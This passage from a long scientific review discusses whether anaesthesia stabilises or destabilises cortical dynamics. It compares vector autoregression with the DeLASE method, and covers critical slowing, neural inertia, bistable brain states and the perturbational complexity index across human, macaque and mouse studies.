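Carhart-Harris suggests that a high dose of 5-MeO-DMT, which can temporarily abolish the sense of self, might push the brain past the critical point into extreme disorder. The mice in the 2024 study received five times the dose that makes mice twitch their heads, a standard sign of a psychedelic effect, and their slow brain activity became less chaotic. This seems to count against the suggestion, but Carhart-Harris also points out that most of the extra entropy under psychedelics is in fast activity, above the 13 Hz at which Toker and colleagues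 cut off their recordings. A fall in K alone also can't show whether the mice's brains approached the edge of chaos from the chaotic side or went past it and became periodic, because K would fall in both cases.

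## Whether anaesthesia stabilises or destabilises the cortex

Toker's results imply that anaesthesia makes slow cortical activity less stable. Three older studies, from 2014, 2015 and 2019, found the reverse in similar recordings. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then developed a new method and found that the cortex became less stable, first under propofol and later under two other anaesthetics.

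If consciousness depends on chaos, chaos should disappear when anaesthesia removes consciousness, which is likely only if anaesthesia stabilises the cortex.

### Stability from a fitted matrix

The older studies used vector autoregression, which predicts each sample of a recording from the one before. If y(n) is the list of voltages at all the electrodes at sample n, the model is

y(n + 1) = A y(n) + noise

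where A is the matrix that makes the prediction errors as small as possible. The model is linear and the brain is not, so researchers fit a new matrix to each short window and assume that the activity is roughly linear within it.

The eigenvalues of A determine what happens to a small disturbance. Any disturbance is a mixture of patterns across the electrodes, called modes, and each time step multiplies each mode by its own eigenvalue. A mode with an eigenvalue of size 0.99 loses 1% of its strength per step, so at 1,000 samples per second it shrinks to 37% in a tenth of a second. A mode grows if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, and persists if the size is exactly 1. If the eigenvalue is complex, the mode also oscillates. "Near instability" means that many eigenvalues have a size close to 1, so disturbances last long enough to spread across the cortex but do not grow without limit.

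*Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings* (Alonso, Proekt and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to three epilepsy patients while an anaesthetist slowly increased their dose of propofol. Each patient had 64 electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients stopped responding to commands between 8.5 and 15 minutes into the recording. The team fitted a matrix to each 200-millisecond window and compared its eigenvalues with those from the first minute, before the drug was given.

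During waking, many modes were close to instability. As the anaesthetic dose rose, the eigenvalues shrank, most clearly for fast oscillations. Surrogate data with the same spectrum at each electrode did not show this change, so the change must depend on how the signals at different electrodes are related. The result also held for windows of 100 milliseconds to one second, and for models that used two or three earlier samples instead of one. But the effect in each window was small. The average p value for the comparison with waking fell from about 0.75 to between 0.2 and 0.3, so the evidence comes from the trend over thousands of overlapping windows.

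In 2015, Guillermo Solovey and colleagues reported the same effect in macaques, under ketamine as well as propofol. *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics* (Alonso, Solovey and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on the macaque recordings, which came from 16 sessions with four monkeys, each with 128 electrodes. Twelve sessions used ketamine with the sedative medetomidine, and four used propofol. A classifier trained on one monkey distinguished waking from anaesthesia well in another. This shows that anaesthesia changes the eigenvalues consistently, but a classifier would work just as well if they had changed in the opposite direction.

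Things other than loss of consciousness also affect these eigenvalues. Blindfolding the monkeys changed them before any drug was given, and an earlier study found that people's brain activity became slightly more stable when they tapped their fingers.

*Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, interprets the eigenvalues as Lyapunov exponents. This is also risky, because the matrix changes from window to window. The interpretation would be correct if a single matrix applied throughout. For example, one rule for a pair of numbers might turn (x, y) into (2y, 0), and another might turn it into (0, 2x). Each rule has only zero eigenvalues and, used alone, reduces every state to zero within two steps. But if the rules alternate, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0). The state doubles at every step, so λ is ln 2. The system can therefore be unstable overall even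 if every window is very stable on its own.

### How DeLASE works

The MIT group's method is called Delayed Linear Analysis for Stability Estimation, or DeLASE. Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues, in *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex*, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2024, suggested that earlier results may have conflicted because few studies had used dense arrays of electrodes inside the cortex, and so researchers could not apply sufficiently rich methods. Even hundreds of electrodes capture only a small part of the brain's state, and DeLASE uses the recent past to fill in some of what is missing:

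1. It applies delay embedding to all the electrodes at once, joining their present voltages to their voltages at a series of earlier moments.
2. It reduces this long list to the combinations that account for most of the variation.
3. It fits a matrix that predicts the next values of these combinations from the present ones. This model is linear too, but a nonlinear system can be represented exactly by a linear one with infinitely many variables, and the delayed voltages provide a finite approximation.
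4. It rewrites the model as a delay differential equation, in which the rate of change now depends on the voltages at several earlier times.
5. It calculates the equation's characteristic roots, which play the same part as the eigenvalues in the older method. The real part of a root is the rate at which a disturbance grows (if positive) or fades (if negative), and the imaginary part gives the frequency at which it oscillates.
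6. It averages the real parts of the 10% of roots that are closest to instability or beyond it.

Even a system with one variable shows why the past matters. In the equation dx/dt = −x(t − d), x is pushed back towards zero according to its value a time d ago. Substituting x = e^(st) gives the equation for the roots, s = −e^(−sd). Without a delay, s is −1, and a disturbance fades to 37% in one time unit. With d = 1, the leading roots are about −0.32 ± 1.34i, so the disturbance oscillates and takes about three times as long to fade. If d is more than about 1.57, the correction comes so late that the disturbance grows.

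Eisen and colleagues tested DeLASE on simulated networks of 1,024 units in which they could calculate λ directly. They gave the method data from only ten units in each network. Its estimates correlated with the true λ at 0.993, compared with 0.714 for vector autoregression.

They also tested how well each method predicted real recordings one millisecond ahead. DeLASE's underlying model did better than simply predicting no change, but autoregression did worse, whether fitted to half a second or 15 seconds of data. This is a serious problem for autoregression, because its estimate of stability depends entirely on how far the fitted eigenvalues differ from 1. Predicting no change is the same as using an autoregressive model whose eigenvalues are all exactly 1, so in this test the fitted differences from 1 made predictions for the next stretch of recording worse.

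### Destabilisation under three anaesthetics

The recordings came from two macaques with about 250 electrodes implanted in the parietal cortex, the auditory cortex and two frontal areas. In both animals and all four areas, the roots moved towards instability under propofol and moved back after the animals opened their eyes. The characteristic recovery time nearly doubled. The p values were below 10⁻¹⁵, but they reflect the large number of windows and roots, which came from only two animals.

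The team also looked at how the cortex responded to real disturbances. The monkeys heard a half-second tone and, half a second after it ended, felt a puff of air. When they were awake, the average activity returned to baseline before the puff, but under propofol it was still oscillating slowly when the puff came.

Propofol strengthens inhibition. When Eisen's team strengthened the inhibitory connections in simulated networks, λ rose, although more inhibition might be expected to calm the brain. MIT News' *Study reveals how anesthesia drug induces unconsciousness* quotes Ila Fiete, one of the senior researchers, on this paradox. Inhibitory cells also inhibit one another, so more inhibition can release other cells from control. However, the connections in these networks are random, and such networks become chaotic when the connection strengths are spread widely enough. Multiplying the inhibitory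 strengths increases the spread. The simulation therefore shows that more inhibition can destabilise a network, but not that propofol destabilises the brain in this way.

A second study led by Eisen appeared in *Cell Reports* in March 2026. *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics* compared propofol with ketamine and dexmedetomidine, a sedative that reduces the release of noradrenaline. All three drugs destabilised the cortex, mainly at low frequencies, and slowed its recovery from tones. The degree of instability also followed moment-to-moment changes in consciousness. Earl Miller, another senior researcher, says in Trafton's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* that one cannot tell from the measure of destabilisation which drug an animal received. Miller's group is developing a monitor that would adjust a patient's dose according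 to the stability of the EEG, and plans a small trial during surgery.

An effect common to all anaesthetics would be useful for monitoring but would pose a problem for a theory of experience, because people can dream under ketamine. A measure that cannot distinguish ketamine from propofol may therefore track responsiveness instead. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* does report a difference between the two drugs, using ECoG from one macaque. Bursts of activity became about ten times rarer under propofol but only slightly rarer under ketamine, and several signs of criticality stayed close to their waking values under ketamine. The two studies' findings are compatible, because the statistics of bursts and the speed of recovery are different properties, but at most one of them can be the common signature of lost consciousness.

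### A fitted network that is more chaotic but less responsive

In *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, Du and Huang (2025) fitted a nonlinear network, which can be chaotic, to two-second stretches of ECoG from a monkey before, during and after anaesthesia. The network had 128 units, one for each electrode. They ran each fitted network from slightly different starting states to find λ, and gave every unit a tiny constant push to see how much the average activity changed.

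λ was highest under anaesthesia, but the response to the push was weakest. These results might seem to conflict, since a chaotic system amplifies small differences. But the differences grow in all directions and can cancel out in the average, as when a crowd scatters without moving anywhere as a whole. Du and Huang also measured the response only five and ten milliseconds after the push, whereas Eisen's team followed the response to a tone for more than a second. A response can start weakly and still take a long time to fade.

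The main uncertainty is whether the brain has the same λ as the fitted networks. When Du and Huang let a network run freely, it soon diverged from the recording. They attribute this to chaos, but a network with the wrong dynamics would also diverge. The networks' connections were weaker and sparser under anaesthesia, which would normally reduce chaos in a random network. Eisen proposed the opposite mechanism, though both studies reached the same conclusion about λ.

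### Human fMRI and EEG

The fMRI evidence points towards destabilisation. López-González, Panda and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of consciousness reduces the stability of brain hubs*, scanned 16 healthy volunteers before, during and after sedation with propofol. They modelled the brain as 214 connected regions, each with a parameter *a* that determines whether the region's own oscillations die out (*a* below zero) or sustain themselves (*a* above zero). When the volunteers were awake, *a* was more negative, especially in the best-connected regions, or hubs. Under propofol the hubs lost much of this extra stability, and they regained it when the volunteers recovered. The team saw a similar loss in patients whose brain injuries had left them unresponsive or minimally conscious.

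However, the parameter *a* describes a region by itself, and the stability of the whole network also depends on how strongly the regions influence one another. In the fitted models, this coupling fell from 2.0 in waking to 0.9 under propofol, so the values of *a* alone do not determine whether the whole brain became less stable. The signals were also slow, with cycles of 14 to 25 seconds.

*Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states* describes a study of 15 people who inhaled the anaesthetic gas xenon. People often stayed conscious for a while as the concentration rose, so the study could separate the effect of the drug from the loss of consciousness. In most of them, the number of unstable modes was more closely related to their level of consciousness than to the amount of xenon. Stability therefore seems to be related to consciousness and not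 just to the presence of a drug.

Eagleman, Chander and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear dynamics captures brain states at different levels of consciousness*, reconstructed attractors from the frontal EEG of surgical patients. In 19 patients, they compared 20 seconds of EEG from before and after propofol made the patient unresponsive, and the attractor's shape differed significantly. In the group's earlier work, the shapes were nearly spherical during waking and flattened under anaesthesia.

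This measures shape, not stability, and a slower signal could explain the result. The team used a delay of four milliseconds, which is 4% of a cycle at 10 Hz and 0.4% at 1 Hz. When slow waves dominate the EEG, the delayed values almost equal the present ones, so the reconstructed points fall close to a line.

### Slower recovery is not chaos

Suppose a disturbance in the waking cortex fades at a rate of 10 per second, and propofol reduces the rate to 5. The cortex then takes twice as long to recover, so in Eisen's terms it is less stable. But λ has risen from −10 to −5, which is still below zero, so the slower recovery does not mean the system is chaotic.

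DeLASE cannot show this either. Its correlation of 0.993 shows that it tracks changes in λ, but not that it identifies where λ crosses zero. Eisen and colleagues say the absolute values depend partly on the electrodes and their position, and that only changes over time are meaningful. In addition, a root with a positive real part in a linear model implies endless growth rather than bounded chaos.

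Both DeLASE and vector autoregression use only the correlations between voltages at different times and electrodes. Filtered noise with the same correlations would give the same result, so neither method can distinguish chaos from noise.

Descriptions of this research often blur the difference. Miller told Trafton that a brain that becomes too excited "goes off into chaotic activity", and the public code for the 2024 study is named *adamjeisen/ChaoticConsciousness*. Eisen's results agree with Toker's on the direction in which anaesthesia changes the cortex, but provide no evidence that either the waking or the anaesthetised cortex is chaotic.

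### Why the results differ

The table lists the main results. Its third column matters because propofol's most obvious effect on the cortex is a large slow wave of about 1 Hz.

| Study | Recording | Treatment of slow waves | Cortex under anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso and colleagues, 2014 | Human ECoG | Kept, but each window lasts only 0.2 seconds | More stable |
| Alonso and colleagues, 2019 | Macaque ECoG | Removed by a filter at 5 Hz | More stable |
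| Eisen and colleagues, 2024 | Electrodes inside macaque cortex | Kept, in 15-second windows | Less stable |
| Du and Huang, 2025 | Macaque ECoG | Kept, in two-second windows | Less stable (higher λ) |

The depth of anaesthesia probably does not explain the difference. The 2014 recordings ended soon after the patients stopped responding, so light anaesthesia might stabilise the cortex and deeper anaesthesia destabilise it. But Eisen's team found that stability changed smoothly and in one direction as anaesthesia deepened. The choice of drug does not explain the difference either. Both groups studied propofol and ketamine, and dexmedetomidine is the active component of medetomidine, which was used in the 2019 study.

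Spatial scale could matter, because electrodes on the surface of the brain average over more cells than electrodes inside it. But Du and Huang found a higher λ in surface recordings from a monkey in the same public collection as the monkeys in the 2019 study. Toker's team also found destabilisation in surface recordings (ECoG).

Frequency is a better explanation. A 200-millisecond window contains only a fifth of a 1 Hz wave, which looks like little more than a slope, and the 2019 study filtered such waves out. The 2014 study found the strongest stabilisation in fast activity, while the 2026 study found destabilisation mainly in slow activity. They could both be right if anaesthesia affects slow and fast modes differently. Suppose an anaesthetic reduces the decay rate of a slow mode from 5 to 2.5 per second and raises that of a fast mode from 100 to 150. The average decay rate rises from 52.5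 to 76.25, so the cortex seems more stable, but the slow mode, which determines how long a disturbance lasts, is half as stable as before. The 2014 study compared whole distributions of eigenvalues, whereas Eisen's main measure uses only the roots closest to instability.

This does not explain everything, because modes near instability became more stable regardless of frequency in the 2014 paper, and the other 90% of the roots also moved towards instability in the 2024 paper.

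The methods may be responsible for the rest. The slow waves of propofol anaesthesia should lower the frequencies of the fitted modes. These frequencies fell with DeLASE but rose in the 2014 study, which suggests that autoregression missed the main change in the signal. Models that use only one earlier sample are particularly limited. *Parsing spatiotemporal dynamical stability in ECoG during seizure onset, propagation, and termination* (2017) found that adding a second earlier sample greatly raised the estimated frequencies of fast modes in recordings of seizures, although the overall picture of stability stayed similar. The correlation of 0.714 is not a sufficient explanation by itself, because a method that usually ranks networks correctly should blur the effect of propofol rather than reverse it.

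Amplifier noise could reverse the measured effect of anaesthesia on stability. The noise is uncorrelated from one sample to the next, so it makes a mode seem to fade faster than it does. If noise makes up 1% of the variance of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99, the fitted eigenvalue is about 0.98, and the apparent rate of decay doubles. Propofol weakens fast activity, so noise may make up more of the signal left after a filter removes the slow waves. The surrogates in the 2014 study count against the simplest version of this explanation, because they contained the same noise at each electrode and showed no stabilisation. But noise could still distort the small differences between neighbouring electrodes, which those surrogates did not preserve.

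DeLASE has a different weakness. A regular rhythm may give the same result as a slow recovery. A limit cycle, such as the swing of a pendulum clock, can be very stable, but a linear model can reproduce its endless oscillation only with a root whose real part is close to zero, which DeLASE would count as near instability. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) describes a slow rhythm in the macaque data that Eisen's team later used. Under propofol, the cells alternated about once a second between firing and near silence. If this rhythm is fairly regular, DeLASE would show less stability even if the cortex corrected disturbances as quickly as before. The slow response to tones might have the same cause, because a tone that restarts the rhythm at the same point in every trial would leave a slow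 oscillation in the average.

Slow waves and unconsciousness can also occur separately. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* reports that stimulating the prefrontal and parietal cortex with a drug that mimics acetylcholine separated the level of consciousness from slow oscillations and several other EEG measures. Destabilisation at low frequencies might therefore be a by-product of anaesthesia rather than the cause of unconsciousness.

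Finally, some researchers use "destabilise" to mean that a whole state is lost. In a model of the cortex and thalamus, *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus* found that more propofol reduces the range of conditions in which the waking state is stable. Anaesthesia must destabilise waking in this sense, because it ends the waking state. But the state that follows could be very stable, with disturbances fading faster than in waking, so both groups could be right about the same patient.

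### An analysis that could settle the dispute

The most useful next step would be to apply both methods to the same recordings, once with activity below 5 Hz and once without it, using 15-second windows throughout. The macaque ECoG from the 2019 study is public, and so is the code for DeLASE. The main explanations predict different results:

- If the frequency band is responsible, both methods should find destabilisation when the slow waves are present and stabilisation when they are absent.
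- If the method is responsible, DeLASE should find destabilisation and autoregression should find stabilisation, with or without the slow waves.
- If the type of electrode is responsible, both methods should find stabilisation in these surface recordings, whichever frequencies they include.

The first result seems most likely, because the studies that gave slow waves their full weight all found destabilisation. Researchers would then have to check whether DeLASE had detected slower recovery from disturbances or just a stronger rhythm. They could test it on a simulated 1 Hz limit cycle that recovers quickly, with the same noise and number of electrodes as the recordings. If DeLASE also classified that signal as unstable, its results under anaesthesia would need another explanation.

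## Testing stability by disturbing the brain and watching transitions

Most estimates of stability under anaesthesia come from recordings of undisturbed brains, in which a regular rhythm can be mistaken for slow recovery. Researchers can test the "semi-stable" part of the claim more directly by disturbing the brain, or by changing its state gradually until it switches. If waking consciousness occupies a basin of attraction, small disturbances should die out and large ones should end the waking state. Recovery should slow as a drug or tiredness weakens that state, and the drug dose at which the brain returns to waking should differ from the dose at which it lost consciousness.

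### Slowing before a switch

Near many bifurcations, a system takes longer and longer to recover from a disturbance, which is called critical slowing. A simple example is

dx/dt = μ − x²

For positive μ, this system has a stable state at x = √μ and an unstable one at x = −√μ, which is the edge of the stable state's basin of attraction. A small disturbance to the stable state fades at a rate of 2√μ. As μ falls from 1 to 0.04, the rate falls from 2 to 0.4, so recovery takes five times as long. At μ = 0 the two states merge and disappear in a fold bifurcation.

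Noise disturbs a system all the time, so slowing should also show up in passive recordings. *Delirium, Caffeine, and Perioperative Cortical Dynamics* describes the usual signs as increases in variance and autocorrelation, the correlation between a signal and its own past. In the example, if the noise is weak, the fall in μ multiplies the variance by five and raises the autocorrelation at a lag of half a time unit from 0.37 to 0.82.

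Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) found both signs in people falling asleep (*Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*). The researchers analysed EEG from 1,011 people with an average age of 69. They described each six-second stretch by 47 features, such as the strength of each rhythm, and calculated its distance from the person's EEG at sleep onset. The average distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep onset, then fell sharply. A fold-bifurcation curve fitted this average closely (R² = 0.96). The curve's tipping point came 4.5 minutes before sleep onset, when 94% of people still counted as awake by the standard criteria.

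The fit for individuals was looser, with an average R² of 0.69 among the 603 people whose sleep was steady enough and whose data the curve could fit. A smooth S-shaped change would also produce a plateau followed by a drop, so the shape of the curve is only moderate evidence for a fold. A stricter test would follow the same people as they wake, because if there is a fold, they should return to wakefulness along a different path.

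The best evidence for propofol comes from *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* (Pullon, Warnaby and Sleigh, 2022), which reanalysed EEG from 16 volunteers who received slowly increasing doses for 40 minutes and then recovered. The volunteers did a word task that required a button press every 15 seconds. The estimated brain concentration eventually reached 4 µg/ml, but a rise of only 0.2 to 0.4 µg/ml around the time they stopped responding was enough to reorganise the EEG. Waves of 10 Hz became more synchronised across the scalp, while the strength of 2 Hz waves stopped varying in a coordinated way. These changes reversed as the volunteers recovered.

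At both transitions, the strength of the waves at different electrodes briefly rose and fell together over periods of minutes. Pullon and colleagues interpret this as critical slowing, but they measure coordination over 205-second windows. If the EEG changes abruptly within a window, many electrodes will show the same step and look coordinated even if recovery from disturbances has not slowed. Coordination did not change in phase-shuffled data, but any shuffling that removes slow coordination would also remove a shared step, so this comparison can't rule out an abrupt change.

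Propofol could also produce the usual signs of critical slowing without a bifurcation nearby. *A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend* reports recordings from 14 people who held an object during a propofol infusion and dropped it when they lost consciousness. Slow activity strengthened and fast activity weakened before they dropped it, as expected from a drug that prolongs inhibition. Slower signals have higher autocorrelation, which is one of those signs, whatever the cause of the slowing.

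Even genuine slowing would not show whether a transition is smooth or abrupt, because it occurs before both kinds. It would, however, be slight evidence against a chaotic transient like that of the logistic map, which shows no such slowing as its lifetime shortens.

### Smooth and abrupt transitions

Pullon and colleagues compared their results with the Kuramoto model, in which oscillators influence one another and can synchronise. In their version, with 500 oscillators, synchrony appears when the coupling strength reaches 2 and then grows continuously. There is only one stable state at each coupling strength, so the model doesn't jump between two basins. This version has no hysteresis, yet they cite other researchers' reports of hysteresis as evidence of a transition.

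*Proximity to explosive synchronization determines network collapse and recovery trajectories* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that allows both kinds of transition. The coupling between its oscillators gets stronger as they synchronise, much as people find it easier to clap in time once others are doing so. If this feedback is strong enough, synchrony appears abruptly, and over a range of coupling strengths the network can be either synchronised or not. In simulations, networks closer to this abrupt kind of transition lost their usual state sooner when disturbed and took longer to regain it.

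The same simulations suggested a way to estimate from a resting EEG how close a brain is to an abrupt transition, based on how often the autocorrelation of synchrony takes extreme values. Among 16 volunteers given propofol, those who scored higher on this measure during three minutes of rest lost consciousness sooner (ρ = −0.67) and took longer to recover (ρ = 0.59). Standard measures of distance from criticality did not predict either time.

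This result is interesting because a recording made before the drug predicts both directions. But with 16 people, the margin of error is wide, roughly −0.25 to −0.88 for the first correlation, and only the alpha rhythm (8 to 13 Hz) reliably predicted both times. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't mathematically derived the link between the score and the type of transition. Their data may overlap with those of Pullon and colleagues, since the two studies share two authors and each has 16 volunteers.

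### Neural inertia

Neural inertia is the brain's tendency to resist changes between waking and unconsciousness. Friedman, Sun and colleagues introduced the idea in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness* (2010), after finding that flies and mice woke at lower anaesthetic concentrations than those at which they had lost consciousness. At concentrations in between, an animal's state depended on its history, as it would in a system with two basins. *Genetic and Anatomical Basis of the Barrier Separating Wakefulness and Anesthetic-Induced Unresponsiveness* points out that this dependence on history is useful because it keeps small or random fluctuations from changing the animal's state.

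A delay in the drug passing from blood to brain can produce the same gap without any inertia. Suppose a person is unconscious whenever the concentration in the brain exceeds 2 µg/ml. The concentration in the blood rises and later falls by 0.1 µg/ml per minute, and the concentration in the brain moves toward it at a rate of 20% of the difference per minute. The brain concentration therefore lags behind by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 µg/ml. The person loses consciousness when the blood concentration rises to 2.5 µg/ml and regains it when the blood concentration falls to 1.5 µg/ml.

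Researchers can correct for the delay, but they have to estimate how fast the drug reaches the brain because they cannot measure its concentration there in a living person. *Evidence of hysteresis in propofol pharmacodynamics* (2017) reports that 19 volunteers seemed to lose and regain responsiveness at different concentrations of propofol, but that a biased estimate of the delay could explain the difference because each dose lasted only seven minutes.

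*The Inert Brain* (Luppi, Spindler and colleagues, 2021) reviews the other human evidence, which is mixed. One team found neural inertia under the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane combined with an opioid, but not under propofol. Another found that slow waves persisted during recovery from both drugs, even at low concentrations. Critics replied that this gap would disappear under a different assumption about the delay.

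Alex Proekt and Max Kelz, who study anaesthesia, answered that a suitable delay can erase a gap even when part of it is real. Suppose the person in the example really loses consciousness at 2.2 µg/ml in the brain and regains it at 1.8. The blood concentrations will be 2.7 and 1.3. Someone who assumes a lag of 0.7 instead of 0.5 will conclude that both changes happened at exactly 2.0. **Blood concentrations alone therefore cannot settle whether people have neural inertia.**

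Holding the dose constant until the drug level in the brain settles avoids the problem. Wasilczuk, Meng and McKinstry-Wu (2022), in *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time*, did this with six mice. On one day, each mouse went from pure oxygen to 0.6% isoflurane, a concentration at which about half of mice are unresponsive. On another day, it reached 0.6% after half an hour at 1.2%. In other mice, the amount of isoflurane in the brain had settled within 12 minutes of a change, so the team tested EEG from 30 to 130 minutes after the final change. For each of the six mice, a computer classifier could still identify from the EEG, better than chance, whether the mouse had come from pure oxygen or from 1.2% isoflurane.

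The classifier's accuracy fell over the 100 minutes in five of the mice and rose in the sixth. Wasilczuk and colleagues see the overall fall as support for a model by Proekt and Andrew Hudson, in which noise moves the brain between two wells. If the average stay in each well is an hour, a difference between groups that start in different wells shrinks to 37% of its original size after 30 minutes and to 2% after two hours. Neural inertia should therefore fade even if the wells do not change.

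Other explanations are possible. The team trained the classifier on EEG from minutes 10 to 30, so its accuracy would also fall if the EEG drifted away from those examples. The mice that came down from 1.2% had also been under anaesthesia for an extra 90 minutes, which might have had an after-effect that slowly wore off.

Luppi and colleagues suggest that neural inertia is such an after-effect, the grogginess that follows sleep. Their reasons are that anaesthetics such as propofol produce something like deep sleep, and that sleepiness lowers the dose needed to keep an animal unconscious. If they are right, people who have just woken from deep natural sleep should need less anaesthetic than usual. Their account is compatible with the two-well model, but if grogginess alone caused the gap, two basins would not be needed to explain it.

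Both accounts can also explain why halothane produces more neural inertia in mice than isoflurane does. Wasilczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to less noise under halothane, which makes switching rarer, whereas Luppi and colleagues think it arises because halothane does not reduce the need for sleep.

### Emergence and switching at a constant dose

Patients recover from anaesthesia in different ways. For *Emergence from general anesthesia and the sleep-manifold*, Hight, Dadok and colleagues (2014) recorded EEG from the foreheads of 84 surgical patients and analysed ten in detail. In five, the alpha rhythm weakened and sped up before they responded. In the other five, the EEG hardly changed as the anaesthetic wore off, until they abruptly woke up. The team chose five clear examples of each pattern, so the even split does not show how common either is.

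If the brain jumps between basins, we would expect an abrupt awakening. But doctors judged recovery by whether patients opened their eyes or followed a command, and a yes-or-no test can make a gradual recovery look sudden. A recording from one spot on the forehead could also stay unchanged while activity elsewhere changed gradually. Hight and colleagues used a model of the cortex to infer that all ten patients passed near a region with two stable states. The model already contained that region, so the result shows how bistability could explain the recordings but does not test whether the brain is bistable.

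Dwell times (how long a brain stays in one state) provide better evidence when the dose is constant. Mice kept at 0.6% isoflurane switch between responding and not responding, although the proportion of responsive mice settles within about two hours. An earlier study by the same group, *resistance to state transitions in responsiveness* (2020), found that drugs at equally strong doses produced very different amounts of switching. Under some drugs, an animal tended to stay in whichever state it was in. The average response would not show this, because a group in which half the mice stay responsive all day has the same average as one in which every mouse changes state every few minutes.

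A system with one state can also switch if it stays near a threshold, but it should then cross it often and briefly. Long stays in both states at the same dose are easier to explain with two basins. But dwell times alone cannot distinguish noise-driven escape from a chaotic transient.

*Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic state* notes that a painful stimulus quickly wakes a sleeper, whereas recovery from anaesthesia depends on the drug leaving the body. This suggests that a waking state remains available during sleep and a large disturbance can push the brain into it. Under a full dose of anaesthetic, there may be no waking basin to reach. However, waking also brings a surge of arousal chemicals, so the stimulus may change the rule governing the brain's activity as well as its current state.

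### Several attractors, a transient or a smooth change

The table compares what three accounts lead us to expect.

| Observation | Several attractors | Chaotic transient | Smooth change with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing before the switch | Expected if the drug weakens the current state | Not expected in the logistic map | Possible |
| Loss and return at different brain concentrations | Expected | Only if the other state survives when the dose is reversed | Only with a slow after-effect |
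| Long stays in both states at a constant dose | Expected with moderate noise | Needs something to restart the chaos | Not expected |
| Abrupt return of responsiveness | Expected | Possible | Possible, because the test is yes-or-no |

The mouse experiments favour a model with several attractors, mainly because animals at a constant dose switch between states in both directions and can stay in either. The sleep study also supports this model, but less strongly. The propofol results fit a smooth change with a threshold about as well as they fit two basins, and the evidence for neural inertia in humans is too uncertain to decide between these explanations.

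None of these results specifically favours a chaotic transient, which would need an additional mechanism, such as noise, to explain spontaneous returns to waking. The two attractors could themselves be chaotic, but these experiments did not test that. **The evidence for two basins supports the word "semi-stable" much better than it supports the word "chaotic".**

### The perturbational complexity index

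The best-known test that disturbs the brain is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013. It measures how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the main steps:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that activates neurons in the cortex beneath it, and a dense array of EEG electrodes records the response for 300 milliseconds.
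2. Software estimates which parts of the cortex produced the response. It makes a table with a row for each part and a column for each moment, and enters 1 where the pulse significantly changed the activity and 0 elsewhere.
3. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm counts how many distinct pieces, c, it needs to describe the table.

If the table has L entries and a fraction p of them are ones, the score is

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

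A table with very few ones, or very many, is easy to compress, and dividing by H corrects for this. A high score requires a response that reaches many regions and differs between them. A response that stays near the coil, or that spreads widely but is much the same everywhere, scores low.

In the 2013 study, healthy people who were awake scored between 0.44 and 0.67. Patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, scored 0.19 to 0.31, and minimally conscious patients, who show some signs, scored 0.32 to 0.49. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested 150 people who could report whether they had been having experiences and set the cut-off at 0.31, which classified all of them correctly. Among patients who could not report, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 vegetative patients scored above the cut-off. Those 9 may have been conscious without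 being able to show it.

These results make PCI one of the best-validated measures of the level of consciousness, but they reveal little about basins. The response to a pulse dies away, and the person stays awake or unconscious as before. Waking and anaesthesia therefore both persist after small disturbances, but the same would be true if there were one stable state that changed smoothly with the dose. The pulse is also too weak to show how large a disturbance would cause a switch.

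PCI records how varied the response is in the first 300 milliseconds, so it does not measure the speed of recovery either. The slow recovery from tones that Eisen's team reported under propofol lasted more than a second. A high score also does not imply chaos, since a stable network with varied connections can produce a complicated response before it returns to rest.

Alnagger, Cardone and colleagues (2025), in *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics to Treat Patients*, used a measure that does include recovery time, but applied it to models fitted to fMRI recordings instead of real brains. They forced one of 90 model regions into a strong oscillation for 100 seconds, released it, and measured the combined size and duration of the after-effect. The after-effect was smaller under propofol (effect size −0.54) and in patients with disorders of consciousness than in waking, and slightly larger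 under LSD (0.11) and psilocybin (0.28) than under placebo.

This may not contradict the finding that anaesthesia slows recovery, because a single score for size and duration cannot show which of them changed, and fMRI tracks much slower activity than the electrodes in Eisen's study. The effect sizes come from comparing thousands of simulations, so they do not show how reliably the measure would separate individual people. In models of individuals, minimally conscious patients did not differ significantly from healthy controls.

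### Ketamine as the decisive case

Propofol usually removes responsiveness and reported experience together, whereas ketamine can separate them. In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding, then measured PCI. It was low under propofol and xenon but stayed near its waking level under ketamine. Unlike the others, the volunteers given ketamine kept their complex brain responses to stimulation and later described vivid experiences (reviewed in Kordas, 2026, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*). PCI therefore followed experience rather than responsiveness.

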